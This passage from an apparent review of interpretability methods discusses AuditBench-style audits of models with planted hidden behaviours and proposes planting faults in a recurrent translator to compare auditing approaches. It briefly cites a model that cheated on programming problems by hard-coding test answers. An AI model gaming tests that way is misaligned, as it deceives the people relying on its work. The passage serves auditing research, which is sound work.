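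The design of the tool mattered as much as the access. When the agent had to write its own openings for the target model to continue, it did no better than with chat alone. In other cases, the agent failed to use good internal evidence. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A tool that splits activations into nameable features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such tools.

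Planted behaviours may also differ from those that arise in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures how much a tool helps an agent predict a model's behaviour, warns that results vary with how researchers plant the behaviour. It is unclear whether the results hold for behaviours that no one planted.

### Choosing an approach for a recurrent translator

The success rates from *AuditBench* are weak evidence about recurrent translators, which are far smaller and aren't trained to hide what they do. But some of the tools have counterparts for these networks. For example, choosing the first words of a language model's answer is much like forcing a decoder to begin with a given word and letting it finish. The finding that a tool's value depends on how people use it probably applies to them too, since a plot of 1,000 units is no easier to use than a list of features.

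| Approach | Access needed | Main cost | What it can establish | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading units | Activations | A person's time | A possible mechanism that makes testable predictions | The unit does not affect the output |
| Probing | Activations | Labelled sentences and control probes | The hidden state contains a property | The decoder ignores the property, or the probe learned it from the labels |
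| Removing or replacing activations | Activations that the researcher can overwrite | Running the test sentences again for every change | The output depends on a unit or direction | The new value is abnormal, or other units make up for the loss |
| Extracting an automaton | Outputs; hidden states are optional | Queries that multiply with the vocabulary and the number of states | A full description of behaviour, if a small one exists | The automaton keeps growing, or the search stops too early |
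| Testing with chosen or varied sentences | Outputs, and sometimes probabilities | Many queries, or time to write and judge sentences | How the output depends on the input, and how often an error occurs | The tests miss the inputs that cause the error |

Testing from the outside makes sense as a first step because it takes less computation. Testing every unit of a 1,000-unit layer on 500 sentences takes 500,000 translations, while checking whether the system makes a particular error at all on those sentences takes only 500. Once a researcher has found a recurring error, they can target it with internal methods, and a few hundred examples are enough to train a probe or choose units to remove.

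Planting a fault in a recurrent encoder-decoder would allow a fair comparison between testing with and without access to the inside. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola planted a link between "However" and the informal "tu" and found it from the outside. Researchers could give the same translator to several teams for equal time, some with only its translations and others with its activations as well. They should include a second fault with a much rarer trigger, such as a particular pair of words far apart in the sentence. Outside tests would be unlikely to hit on that pair by chance, so access to the hidden states would be most likely to help there.
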